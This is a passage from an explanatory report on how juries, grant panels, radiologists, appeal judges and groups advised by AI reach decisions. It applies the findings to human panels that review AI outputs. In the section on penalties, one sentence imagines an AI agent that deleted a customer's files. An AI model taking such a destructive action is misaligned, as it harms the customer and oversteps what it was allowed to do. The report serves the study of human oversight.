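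Discussion does not benefit every defendant. MacCoun (1990), in *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, gave mock jurors a case with either an attractive or an unattractive defendant. The defendant's looks made no difference to jurors' opinions before discussion, but afterwards opinion shifted towards acquittal only for the attractive defendant. Discussion might similarly lead reviewers to find more excuses for a chatbot with a friendly tone, though nobody seems to have tested this.

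### Why damages go up

Discussion can have the opposite effect on the size of a penalty. In *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed over 500 mock juries. They considered cases about punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Jurors first wrote down their own judgements, then discussed the case in their six-person juries and tried to agree. Some juries chose an amount in dollars, and others rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment on a scale from 0 to 8.

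When juries chose a dollar amount, they systematically awarded more than their median member had wanted before deliberating. The researchers called this the severity shift. In 27% of the juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had written down, so many of these juries did more than compromise between their members' amounts.

On the rating scale, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. Psychologists call this group polarization, which means that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already favour. David Myers and Martin Kaplan had reported the same pattern in 1976 with mock juries judging traffic cases. After discussion, their jurors became harsher on defendants who had seemed guilty and more lenient on those who had seemed innocent. One explanation is that a group leaning one way mostly produces arguments for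 that side, so each member hears new reasons to go further. Another is that people want to be at least as committed to a shared value as their colleagues, so they adjust their views when they learn what the others think.

Dollar awards generally rose, which polarization alone can't explain. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants a larger award can say that a rich company wouldn't notice a small one, while a juror who wants a smaller award may seem to be excusing the company and has no obvious figure to stop at.

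The dollar scale may also contribute, because one very large figure can pull up the average. Suppose six jurors would award $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $2 million. Their median is $150,000, but their average is $475,000. A jury that awarded the average would appear to have become harsher even if nobody had changed their mind. This can't account for the juries that awarded more than their harshest member would have, but it may explain part of the general rise. An 8-point scale leaves much less room for this effect.

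Discussion also made the dollar awards less predictable. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, lists this among the main findings of a book on some twenty experiments, which includes this research. Adding jurors should steady an award if the jury averages its members' opinions, but talking can undo the benefit. (Exxon, which was contesting a very large award of punitive damages over an oil spill, paid for part of the research. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on it for that reason. The funding does not make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want independent replications.)

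### Milder verdicts and harsher penalties

A jury can therefore become milder when it decides guilt and harsher when it sets a penalty. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ in three ways. A criminal jury chooses between two verdicts, and its standard of proof favours the defendant. Jurors who set damages choose from a scale with no upper limit and have no rule for preferring a lower figure when in doubt. They have also usually been told that the defendant did something wrong, so they start out inclined to punish.

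Whoever designs a review procedure can influence panel size, time pressure and the severity of judgements. A panel asked "Should we block this answer?" is roughly like a jury deciding guilt. A panel asked how many days to suspend an AI agent that deleted a customer's files is more like a jury setting damages. The second panel might choose a longer suspension than most of its members wanted. It could reduce this risk by choosing among a few fixed periods, or by taking the median of the suspensions its members wrote down beforehand.

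In this research, groups are sometimes harsher than individuals and sometimes more lenient. Discussion would probably polarize harm ratings on a fixed scale, raising them for outputs that already worried most reviewers and lowering them for outputs that did not, such as the drug answer. If the pharmacist rates that answer's harm at 9 out of 10 and her colleagues rate it at 2 and 1, polarization would produce a low final rating unless she can persuade them about the dose.

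### Deadlines and what a group leaves out

Time pressure makes people work faster but less well. Moore and Tenney (2012), in *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity*, conclude from their review that it limits exploration and makes people rely more on familiar strategies and mental shortcuts. They also point out that extra time brings diminishing returns, so a generous deadline can take up time better spent elsewhere.

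Time pressure has been studied less in groups than in individuals. In *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, Karau and Kelly (2004) describe the research as small but growing and interpret it through their Attentional Focus Model, in which people who are short of time concentrate on whatever seems most important for finishing the task and neglect the rest. So a deadline may do little harm if the important facts are obvious, and may even reduce idle talk, but it does more harm when the group needs a fact that seems unimportant at first.

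On the panel that reviewed the hospital's appointment system, each member had a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they knew. If a shorter meeting halved that chance to 25%, without changing what members thought was important, the chance of the panel hearing a fact that all three members knew would fall from 87.5% to 58%. The chance of it hearing all three reasons for blocking, each known to only one member, would fall eightfold, from 12.5% to 1.6%.

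Haste can also become a habit. Janice Kelly and Joseph McGrath (1985) gave groups a series of tasks with different time limits. Groups that began with a short limit worked faster and produced lower-quality work, and they tended to keep up that pace when they later had more time. Similarly, a safety team that reviews forty easy outputs in an hour may spend only ninety seconds on the next one, even when nobody is rushing the team.

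Other experiments suggest that people under pressure borrow time from later work. Anuj Shah and colleagues (2012) gave participants a series of small tasks and let them borrow time from later ones. Those with little time borrowed heavily and did worse overall, unlike those with plenty. A review panel with a fixed afternoon may spend too long on its first disputed case and rush the last ones, so the order of the cases could affect the decisions.

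### How fast first preferences harden

Deadlines also influence how members treat one another's opinions. Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues study the "need for closure", the desire for a definite answer. Some people have more of it than others, and experimenters can increase it with a deadline or with noise that makes thinking unpleasant.

In one of their experiments, published in 1993, pairs of people acted as jurors in a civil case. Some participants had received a legal analysis that supported one side, so they arrived with a firm opinion. Others had nothing to base an opinion on. The noise of a running printer made participants with an opinion harder to persuade and those without one easier to persuade. Pressure to finish can make people stubborn or compliant, depending on whether they already have an opinion. The engineer on the drug-dose panel has read and liked the answer, so a rushed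 meeting would probably make him less willing to listen to the pharmacist. A fourth reviewer who had not read the answer might agree with whoever spoke first.

Groups also become less patient with dissent. Kruglanski and Donna Webster found in 1991 that group members thought worse of a colleague who disagreed near the deadline than of one who disagreed earlier. In later work by Eraldo De Grada and colleagues, four-person groups with a high need for closure put more pressure on members to conform and shared the discussion less equally. The pharmacist should therefore bring up the dose in the first minute, and a chair who expects time to be short could ask for objections first.

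Time pressure affects negotiators in a similar way. Carsten De Dreu (2003) found that negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes, were less likely to drop the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and reached worse agreements. The study is weaker evidence about panels, because negotiators have conflicting interests while reviewers are supposed to want the same result. But it suggests that people who are short of time are less likely to correct a false assumption they brought with them.

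The evidence is consistent with hurried groups sticking more closely to their first preference, but none of these experiments shows that haste makes groups harsher. When Kelly and Karau (1999) had three-person groups choose between two cholesterol drugs, the choices depended strongly on the preferences members brought to the meeting, and time pressure could improve or worsen a decision depending on what the group discussed. A rushed panel should therefore usually make the decision it favoured at the start, whether that was to release or to block.

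It is unclear whether time pressure also makes decisions more extreme. The pressure to agree could push everyone towards the majority's position. But if groups polarize because members hear new arguments for the side they already favour, a shorter discussion would supply fewer of those arguments and could produce a smaller shift. The experiments on deadlines can't settle this because they mostly measured quality, persuasion or conformity.

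### Allow, restrict or block

No experiment appears to have varied both panel size and time pressure and measured how severe the decisions were. Valenti and Downing studied size and severity but not deadlines. Sunstein and colleagues measured severity in juries of a single size, and most deadline studies used groups of two to four and did not involve punishment. The implications for a review panel are therefore inferences, not experimental results.

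Suppose a panel can allow an output, restrict it or block it. To restrict an output might mean showing it only to doctors. The panel gives each possible result a loss, on a scale where the worst result counts as 100:

| Decision | Loss if the output is harmless | Loss if the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 100 |
| Restrict | 3 | 30 |
| Block | 10 | 0 |

If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 100p for allowing the output, 3 + 27p for restricting it and 10 − 10p for blocking it. The panel should allow the output when p is below about 4%, restrict it between 4% and 19%, and block it above 19%. It should therefore block some outputs that are probably harmless. If the panel could only allow or block, the same losses would put the threshold for blocking at about 9%, whereas a criminal jury that treats a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal needs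 to be 91% sure of guilt to convict.

This could reverse the leniency asymmetry. An unanswered doubt favours acquittal in a criminal trial, but on this panel it would favour blocking, so reviewers who want to block should have the easier task. The reversal is a plausible prediction from MacCoun and Kerr's explanation, but they tested only a standard that favours the defendant and one that favours neither side. The prediction also assumes that reviewers know the panel's standard and apply it. If the engineer starts from the usual idea that an accuser must prove the case, he may demand near-certainty from the pharmacist when a 9% chance of a dangerous dose would be enough to block.

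Restriction is an attractive compromise when members disagree, and sometimes it is right. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of harm at 2%, 6% and 30%. Those estimates would lead them to allow, restrict and block respectively, and their average of 12.7% also falls in the range for restriction. But the calculation assumes that restriction prevents most of the harm. If the panel "restricts" the drug answer by adding advice to consult a doctor, many patients will still take the tablet every day. If the advice prevents none of the harm, restriction is worse than allowing the answer at every probability below 100%, because it has drawbacks and protects nobody. The panel must then choose between allowing and blocking, and it should block because 12.7% is above the 9% threshold, although a simple vote would release the answer by two to one.

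The default outcome when a panel can't agree also matters more with larger panels and shorter deadlines. If larger panels hang more often, as larger juries do, and short meetings leave more disputes unresolved, more reviews will end without a decision. A hung jury usually leaves the prosecutor free to try again, but a review panel that runs out of time may release the output by default. When a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, it would be safer to hold the output and send it to a second panel that has not heard how the first one voted. This would delay some harmless outputs, but a company that avoided the delay by releasing undecided outputs would miss more harms.

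## Working panels in research funding, medicine and the courts

Unlike most participants in the laboratory and mock-jury experiments, grant reviewers, radiologists and appeal judges are professionals, and their panels fund laboratories, send women for biopsies and settle lawsuits. Studies of these panels can measure how much members influence one another in their ordinary work. They are less useful for judging whether a panel was right, because nobody learns how a rejected research project would have turned out, and there is no independent way to check the decision in an appeal. Breast screening comes closest to allowing such a check, because further tests usually settle whether a woman has cancer, but women whom the radiologists clear don't have those tests.

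### Grant panels that agree internally but not with one another

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to score applications for research money. NIH keeps the meetings confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues set up four panels of their own (*'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, 2017). They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and used 25 real applications for cancer research, with the applicants' names changed. In each panel of 8 to 12 people, three assigned reviewers read an application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. Afterwards the assigned reviewers announced their final scores, the other members scored privately, and the panel's score was the average of all these scores.

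Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

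Three panels gave the same application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards. A fourth panel had scored it too poorly to discuss it.

Panels can move further apart even as the members of each panel converge. Suppose two panels each start with scores of 2, 3 and 5. If both settle on their average, they end at 3.3. If one follows its most enthusiastic member and the other follows its harshest, they end at 2 and 5. The groups that Navajas and colleagues studied also moved further apart as their members converged.

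Part of the agreement within NIH panels comes from the agency's procedure. Members who did not read an application in detail are expected to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, or to tell the panel if they don't. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes members' scores as anchored to the announced scores.

The fall in agreement between panels may also be partly an artefact, because panels discussed only their better applications, and agreement tends to look lower when applications are of similar quality. Pier and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after, just short of statistical significance. There is therefore good evidence that discussion failed to bring the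 panels together, but weaker evidence that it drove them apart.

### How talk about scores moves scores

Pier and colleagues recorded the meetings and found 71 moments of "score calibration talk", when members discussed what a score meant or whether it was justified. In 56 of them a reviewer explained their own score, and in 15 someone challenged another person's.

On one panel, the three assigned reviewers had each announced a score of 4 for an application when the chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very good score. Another member agreed, and within seconds all three reviewers changed their scores to 5, a worse rating. The chair had given an opinion about which score fitted the criticisms but no new facts about the research. A second panel had started from the same average score for that application, 3.0, and stayed there.

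Panels with more challenges between members also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between score changes and reviewers' explanations of their own scores was only 0.11. Both figures come from just four panels. Members may have challenged one another more when the scores already needed changing, so the correlation can't establish that challenges caused the changes.

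Discussion may matter less to applicants than these shifts suggest. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Reviewers' agreement is also not this low at every funder. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships and training grants, groups of three experts agreed closely before and after they met, perhaps partly because most proposals were strong.

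Choosing different reviewers may not help much when agreement is low. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience and expertise, were only weakly associated with agreement.

A safety team should therefore not treat close agreement within a panel as proof that its harm ratings are reliable. The members may have agreed only on what "7 out of 10" means in their own meeting. Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel the same benchmark applications and moving reviewers between groups. A safety team could do the same with AI outputs. It could also send a sample of ordinary outputs to two panels to see how often the decision depends on who reviews them.

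### Two readers for one mammogram

In most European breast-screening programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether the woman should return for more tests. In the United States one reader is the norm. Programmes with two readers settle disagreements in one of three ways:

- They recall the woman if either reader asks for it.
- The readers, sometimes with colleagues, discuss the case until they reach a consensus.
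- A third reader decides.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examines a Dutch programme in which two readers judged each screen without seeing the other's decision, and a woman was recalled if either reader asked for it. Across 99,013 screens, the second reader found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms (recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer). That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader alone.

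Settling disputes by discussion or a third reader can reduce false alarms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records from 43 English centres, some of which used a third reader and others a group consensus. The table compares the Dutch results with those for 382,490 English women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision:

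| Result per 1,000 women | Recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 29.6 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, recall if either reader asks | 35.8 | 7.0 | 28.7 |
| England, first reader alone | 50.9 | 8.0 | 42.9 |
| England, after consensus or a third reader | 39.6 | 8.8 | 30.8 |

The English procedure found more cancers than the first reader alone, with 28% fewer false alarms. The English centres would have recalled about 67 women per 1,000 if they had recalled everyone whom either reader picked out, and about 31 per 1,000 if they had required both readers to agree.

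These comparisons probably make the English procedure look slightly better than it is. If a reader suspected cancer but the consensus group sent the woman home, she had no further tests, so if she did have cancer, the figures don't count it as found by that reader. Readers might also work differently without a colleague to catch their mistakes.

Evidence from other programmes points the same way. A review of 17 studies, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008), found that double reading generally increased both cancers found and recalls. When programmes settled disagreements by arbitration, the odds of finding a cancer rose by between 2% and 15%, and the odds of recall fell by between 4% and 8%. (The review did not separate consensus from a third reader in those figures, so they can't settle which is better.)

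When readers discuss a case, they can also overrule the one who is right. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with consensus found 37 more cancers than single reading, but the readers dismissed one cancer that the first reader had suspected. Two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader had noticed. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, report that one screening unit discussed 815 disputed cases in two years, recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. Any cancers among the other 503 women would have been found only later.

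Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some low-grade cancers might never harm the woman. In the Dutch study, 59% of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught.

If any reviewer on the drug-dose panel could block an answer, the pharmacist could protect patients from a wrong dose without needing the others to agree. The administrator could also block good answers because of a half-remembered warning. Sending disputes to an additional reviewer would prevent some of these mistaken blocks, but that reviewer would be unlikely to side with the pharmacist for the right reason unless they could check the dose.

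### When the second reader can see the first decision

Cooper and colleagues also compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall the woman, the second disagreed 33.0% of the time if they could see that decision and 38.6% of the time if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

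Second readers who saw that the first reader had requested a recall were apparently more inclined to agree. Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could, with no clear difference in cancers found. The effect was modest, but it matters because recalls that both readers agree on usually skip the discussion that could have prevented a false alarm.

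The centres were not randomly assigned to these arrangements. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid the first decision from the second reader, though this could not have influenced them, so the centres probably differed in other ways. Six centres used both arrangements and showed a similar pattern in final recalls, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect. Hiding the first decision takes little effort in a computerised review system, so a safety team could reasonably adopt the practice on this evidence.

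### Replacing some second readers with AI

Breast screening programmes have long looked for a machine that could save a second reader's time. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 trial in which one reader with a computer aid found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, and the two readers recalled 3.4%.

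The Swedish MASAI trial of a newer system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

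The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but it amounts to only about 11 women in groups of roughly 53,000. The evidence that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure is stronger than the evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

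Other results favoured the AI more clearly. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

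MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from highlighting suspicious areas and how much from sending the riskiest scans to two people. It does suggest that a panel doesn't need the same number of reviewers for every case. A company could send most AI outputs to one person and the riskiest to two or more, provided the automated risk score rates the dangerous ones as high risk. MASAI's system was trained on mammograms, which vary far less than chatbot answers or an agent's conduct. If the score rated the wrong drug dose as low risk, only the engineer would review it.

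### Judges and their colleagues

Federal appeals in the United States usually go to panels of three judges, whom courts assign at random. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge votes differently with different colleagues without worrying that some kinds of panel receive easier cases. Lawyers call such differences "panel effects". McCloud (2025) sees them as reflecting the strengths of group decisions, which bring in wider knowledge and can correct individual mistakes and biases.

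Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as discrimination and environmental rules. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough guide to the judge's politics. In areas of law where party predicted votes, judges voted for the liberal side this often:

| Judge appointed by | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
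|---|---|---|---|
| A Democratic president | 45% | 51% | 63% |
| A Republican president | 30% | 35% | 44% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. The majority also behaved differently when the third judge was an appointee of the other party, even though two judges can outvote one. Across all the cases, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61% of the time, compared with 50% for panels of two Democratic appointees and one Republican. Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34% of the time, compared with 39% for panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic.

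The extra distance between unmixed panels resembles the polarization in mock juries. But a liberal vote isn't correct or incorrect in itself, so these numbers can't show that mixed panels apply the law better. The sample also leaves out unpublished decisions, which are mostly easy cases, and disputes that never reached an appeal, so the effects across all of a court's work would be smaller.

### Persuasion, avoiding dissent or fear of exposure

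Judges may persuade one another, because two colleagues' agreement is some evidence about the law. A panel of like-minded judges may also never hear the best argument for the other side.

A lone judge may also vote with the others without being convinced. A dissent takes time to write, seldom changes the result and can strain relations with people the judge will work with for years. Sunstein and colleagues call the resulting vote a "collegial concurrence". The term covers votes by judges who have changed their minds and by judges who think dissent isn't worth the trouble, and the data don't show which is which.

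Neither can the exceptions they found. In cases about abortion and the death penalty, judges' votes differed by party but did not clearly depend on their colleagues. Strong convictions may make judges harder to persuade, or colleagues may take less offence at a dissent on a matter of conscience. (The sample included only 101 abortion cases, so a modest influence could have gone unnoticed.)

Fear of exposure could explain why a lone judge sways the majority. If two judges stretch the law, the third can write a dissent that draws the attention of a higher court. Kastellec's *Hierarchical and Collegial Politics on the U.S. Courts of Appeals* models this idea and predicts that a lone judge will have more influence when the Supreme Court shares that judge's politics.

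In Kim's *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, judges on mixed panels voted differently depending on how the views of the whole regional court compared with those of the panel. Persuasion within the panel alone should not produce this difference, so the result suggests that judges consider what may happen after the decision, though they may be persuading one another as well.

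Expertise also appears to affect how panel members vote. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who sat with a specialist in the relevant area of law were especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. Specialists also voted more consistently with their own ideology than other judges did. Colleagues who defer to an expert's knowledge may therefore adopt the expert's values too. A hospital panel can reasonably trust the pharmacist about the dose because of her training, but her training doesn't justify letting her decide alone how much risk the hospital should accept.

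*Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* finds that the link between a panel's composition and its votes is relatively recent, so panel effects are not an inevitable result of putting three judges together. If fear of exposure partly explains these effects, a lone objector on a review panel would have more influence when someone outside the panel reads dissents and can reopen the case.

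## Experiments in which groups decide with an AI's recommendation in view

In breast screening, a second reader who can see that the first wants to recall a woman is a little more likely to agree. An AI recommendation can have a wider effect, because every member of a panel may see it before forming an opinion. If the AI is wrong, the members may then all make the same mistake and be less able to correct one another.

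### A second crew member in the cockpit

In aviation research in the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid.

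*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced what needed doing. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

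Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, 88.7 against 83.7 for students without the aid. A safety team that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could therefore overlook how much worse an aid made them at catching the problems it missed.

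Skitka's next experiment added a second person. There was good reason to expect this to help, since two people have two chances to notice a problem and may work harder when someone else is present. But people also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

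The new experiment had 144 students, who formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In the two-person crews, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments and had to solve multiplication problems, in place of a real co-pilot's other work. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

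*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that, across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

Missing 1.85 of six events is a rate of 31%. If two people each missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and a two-person crew would average about 0.6 misses. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have detected a drop that large, but the crews varied so much that it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half an error per crew. The result is therefore good evidence that the second person was not a fully independent check, but weaker evidence against a modest benefit. The multiplication problems may also have made the co-pilots poor monitors,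 although reviewers at a technology company have other work too.

Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, some were told that they must, and a third group was taught about automation bias and the errors it causes. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Neither telling students that they must check nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction clearly helped. No training reduced omission errors. Teaching reviewers how people go wrong with AI may therefore help, but an on-screen reminder to check the AI's work probably won't help much.

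The participants were students, not pilots. In a parallel study at NASA, professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but it included no pilots working alone for comparison.

### Groups and individuals with the same AI advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about the defendant, such as age, race, current charge and earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, so the researchers knew who had reoffended.

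The participants were 326 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They began with practice cases that revealed the right answers, so they could see that the algorithm was often wrong. Then 93 people judged six new cases alone, and 92 groups judged six together in a text chat. The researchers tried to form groups of three, but people dropped out, leaving 49 groups of three and 43 of two. Each group had to agree on one answer before moving on, and each member earned 40 cents for every correct answer.

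Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they used the AI differently:

| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI's prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |

Groups accepted incorrect AI recommendations, an error called over-reliance, more often than individuals did. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy was nearly the same. The test cases came from a set on which the AI was right only 56.7% of the time. If groups and individuals kept accepting correct and incorrect recommendations at these rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, groups would be right about 72% of the time and individuals about 61%.

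That calculation favours groups, but a panel meant to catch an AI's mistakes should be judged by how often it overturns wrong predictions. Groups overturned 32% of them and individuals overturned 47%. In a pilot study, people judged the same profiles without seeing the AI's predictions. They were right 47.5% of the time, and their answers matched the AI's 42.3% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, these figures and the AI's accuracy imply that they were right in about 56% of the cases the AI got wrong. Seeing the prediction seems to have made individuals less likely to correct the AI, and deciding as a group seems to have made them less likely still. The comparison with the pilot is rough because its participants were different people.

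### The AI as opening position, evidence and tiebreaker

In the chat logs, some groups began their discussion with the AI's prediction. One member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Other members used the prediction to support an opinion they had formed from the defendant's record. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added that the machine agreed.

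Groups also used the prediction to settle disputes. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The member who thought he might reoffend then offered to go along with the others. The group needed a single answer and used the AI's, although nobody had given a new reason to believe it.

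Groups could also reject the AI's advice quickly. One member said that the machine predicted a defendant would reoffend and that the case "could go either way". A second disagreed, pointing out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile. The other two accepted this at once. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when every member has a weak opinion and the opinions conflict, but reject it when someone objects strongly. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on selected chats and they did not test it separately.

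Tie-breaking alone could explain most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose that every member would follow the AI as often as the individuals did, that groups of three adopt their majority's view, and that groups of two adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagree. With 49 groups of three and 43 of two, and members who judge independently, the results would be:

| Measure | Predicted by tie-breaking | Observed in groups |
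|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 74% | 73% |
| Accepted the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 65% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI's prediction when it was right | 23% | 24% |

The close match does not prove that groups behaved this way, because other habits could produce similar totals, such as giving extra weight to whatever the group discusses first. Some groups of two had also started with three people. But the calculation suggests that groups could have become more reliant on the AI without anyone trusting it more. If tie-breaking is the cause, groups of two should follow the AI much more often than groups of three, which a future experiment could check. A company with two reviewers can avoid the problem by sending disagreements to a third person who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation.

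Individuals were less confident in their answer when they rejected the AI's prediction, but groups showed no similar drop. When they correctly overturned the AI's prediction, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals. A panel that has found an error may therefore defend its decision more firmly than a single reviewer would.

Groups also gave the AI more credit than individuals did when it had helped them reach a correct answer. When the final answer was wrong, groups and individuals did not differ clearly in how much responsibility they assigned to the AI. This is mildly reassuring, since groups did not use the AI as a scapegoat. But participants had only a small bonus at stake, and reviewers who might lose their jobs over a missed harm have more reason to shift blame.

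Thirteen groups had members who differed sharply in how a defendant's race or charge affected their predictions. These groups followed the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups, but were no more accurate. The comparison is exploratory and includes only thirteen such groups, but it shows why a safety team should not treat lower reliance as a success in itself.

The experiment is weaker evidence about expert panels, because the participants were anonymous strangers with no special knowledge of crime. A pharmacist who knows the right dose has a much stronger reason to reject an AI's answer than they had. COMPAS was also not very accurate. Reviewers who work with a more accurate AI will see fewer errors, but they may also be less prepared for them. In Skitka's first experiment, the students had an aid that was right most of the time, and they followed about two-thirds of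 its wrong instructions.

### Whether the group or the AI goes first

One way to limit the AI's influence is to let the group discuss the question before it sees the recommendation. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, tried this with master's students in Milan. Teams of four and individuals working alone solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot, whose answers the researchers had written beforehand. Thirteen answers were correct and six were wrong. The first nine were correct, which gave the students time to develop some trust in the chatbot.

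Every student first spent a minute answering privately. Some teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute, saw the chatbot's answer, and had another minute to reach a final decision. Other teams saw the chatbot's answer right away and had two minutes to discuss it.

| Arrangement | Correct before group discussion or AI advice | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Group discusses first | 50.0% | 75.0% |
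| AI answers first | 57.9% | 78.9% |

Teams that discussed first finished slightly lower, but they had also started lower and improved by slightly more. They were less likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers and more likely to reject its right ones. The paper reports no test of whether the order affected accuracy, and such a test would mean little with so few teams. (It gives the number of teams as six, but its statistics imply seven.) Teams that saw the AI's answer first also had twice as long to discuss it. The experiment therefore can't establish which order is better.

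The results help separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the AI. Among the teams that discussed first, a confidence-weighted combination of the members' private answers produced 38 errors in 76 attempts. The teams made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after seeing the chatbot's answers. The larger improvement in these teams therefore came after the AI's advice, although Natali and colleagues call deliberation the most powerful way to improve performance. Some of that larger improvement may have come from the extra minute of talk.

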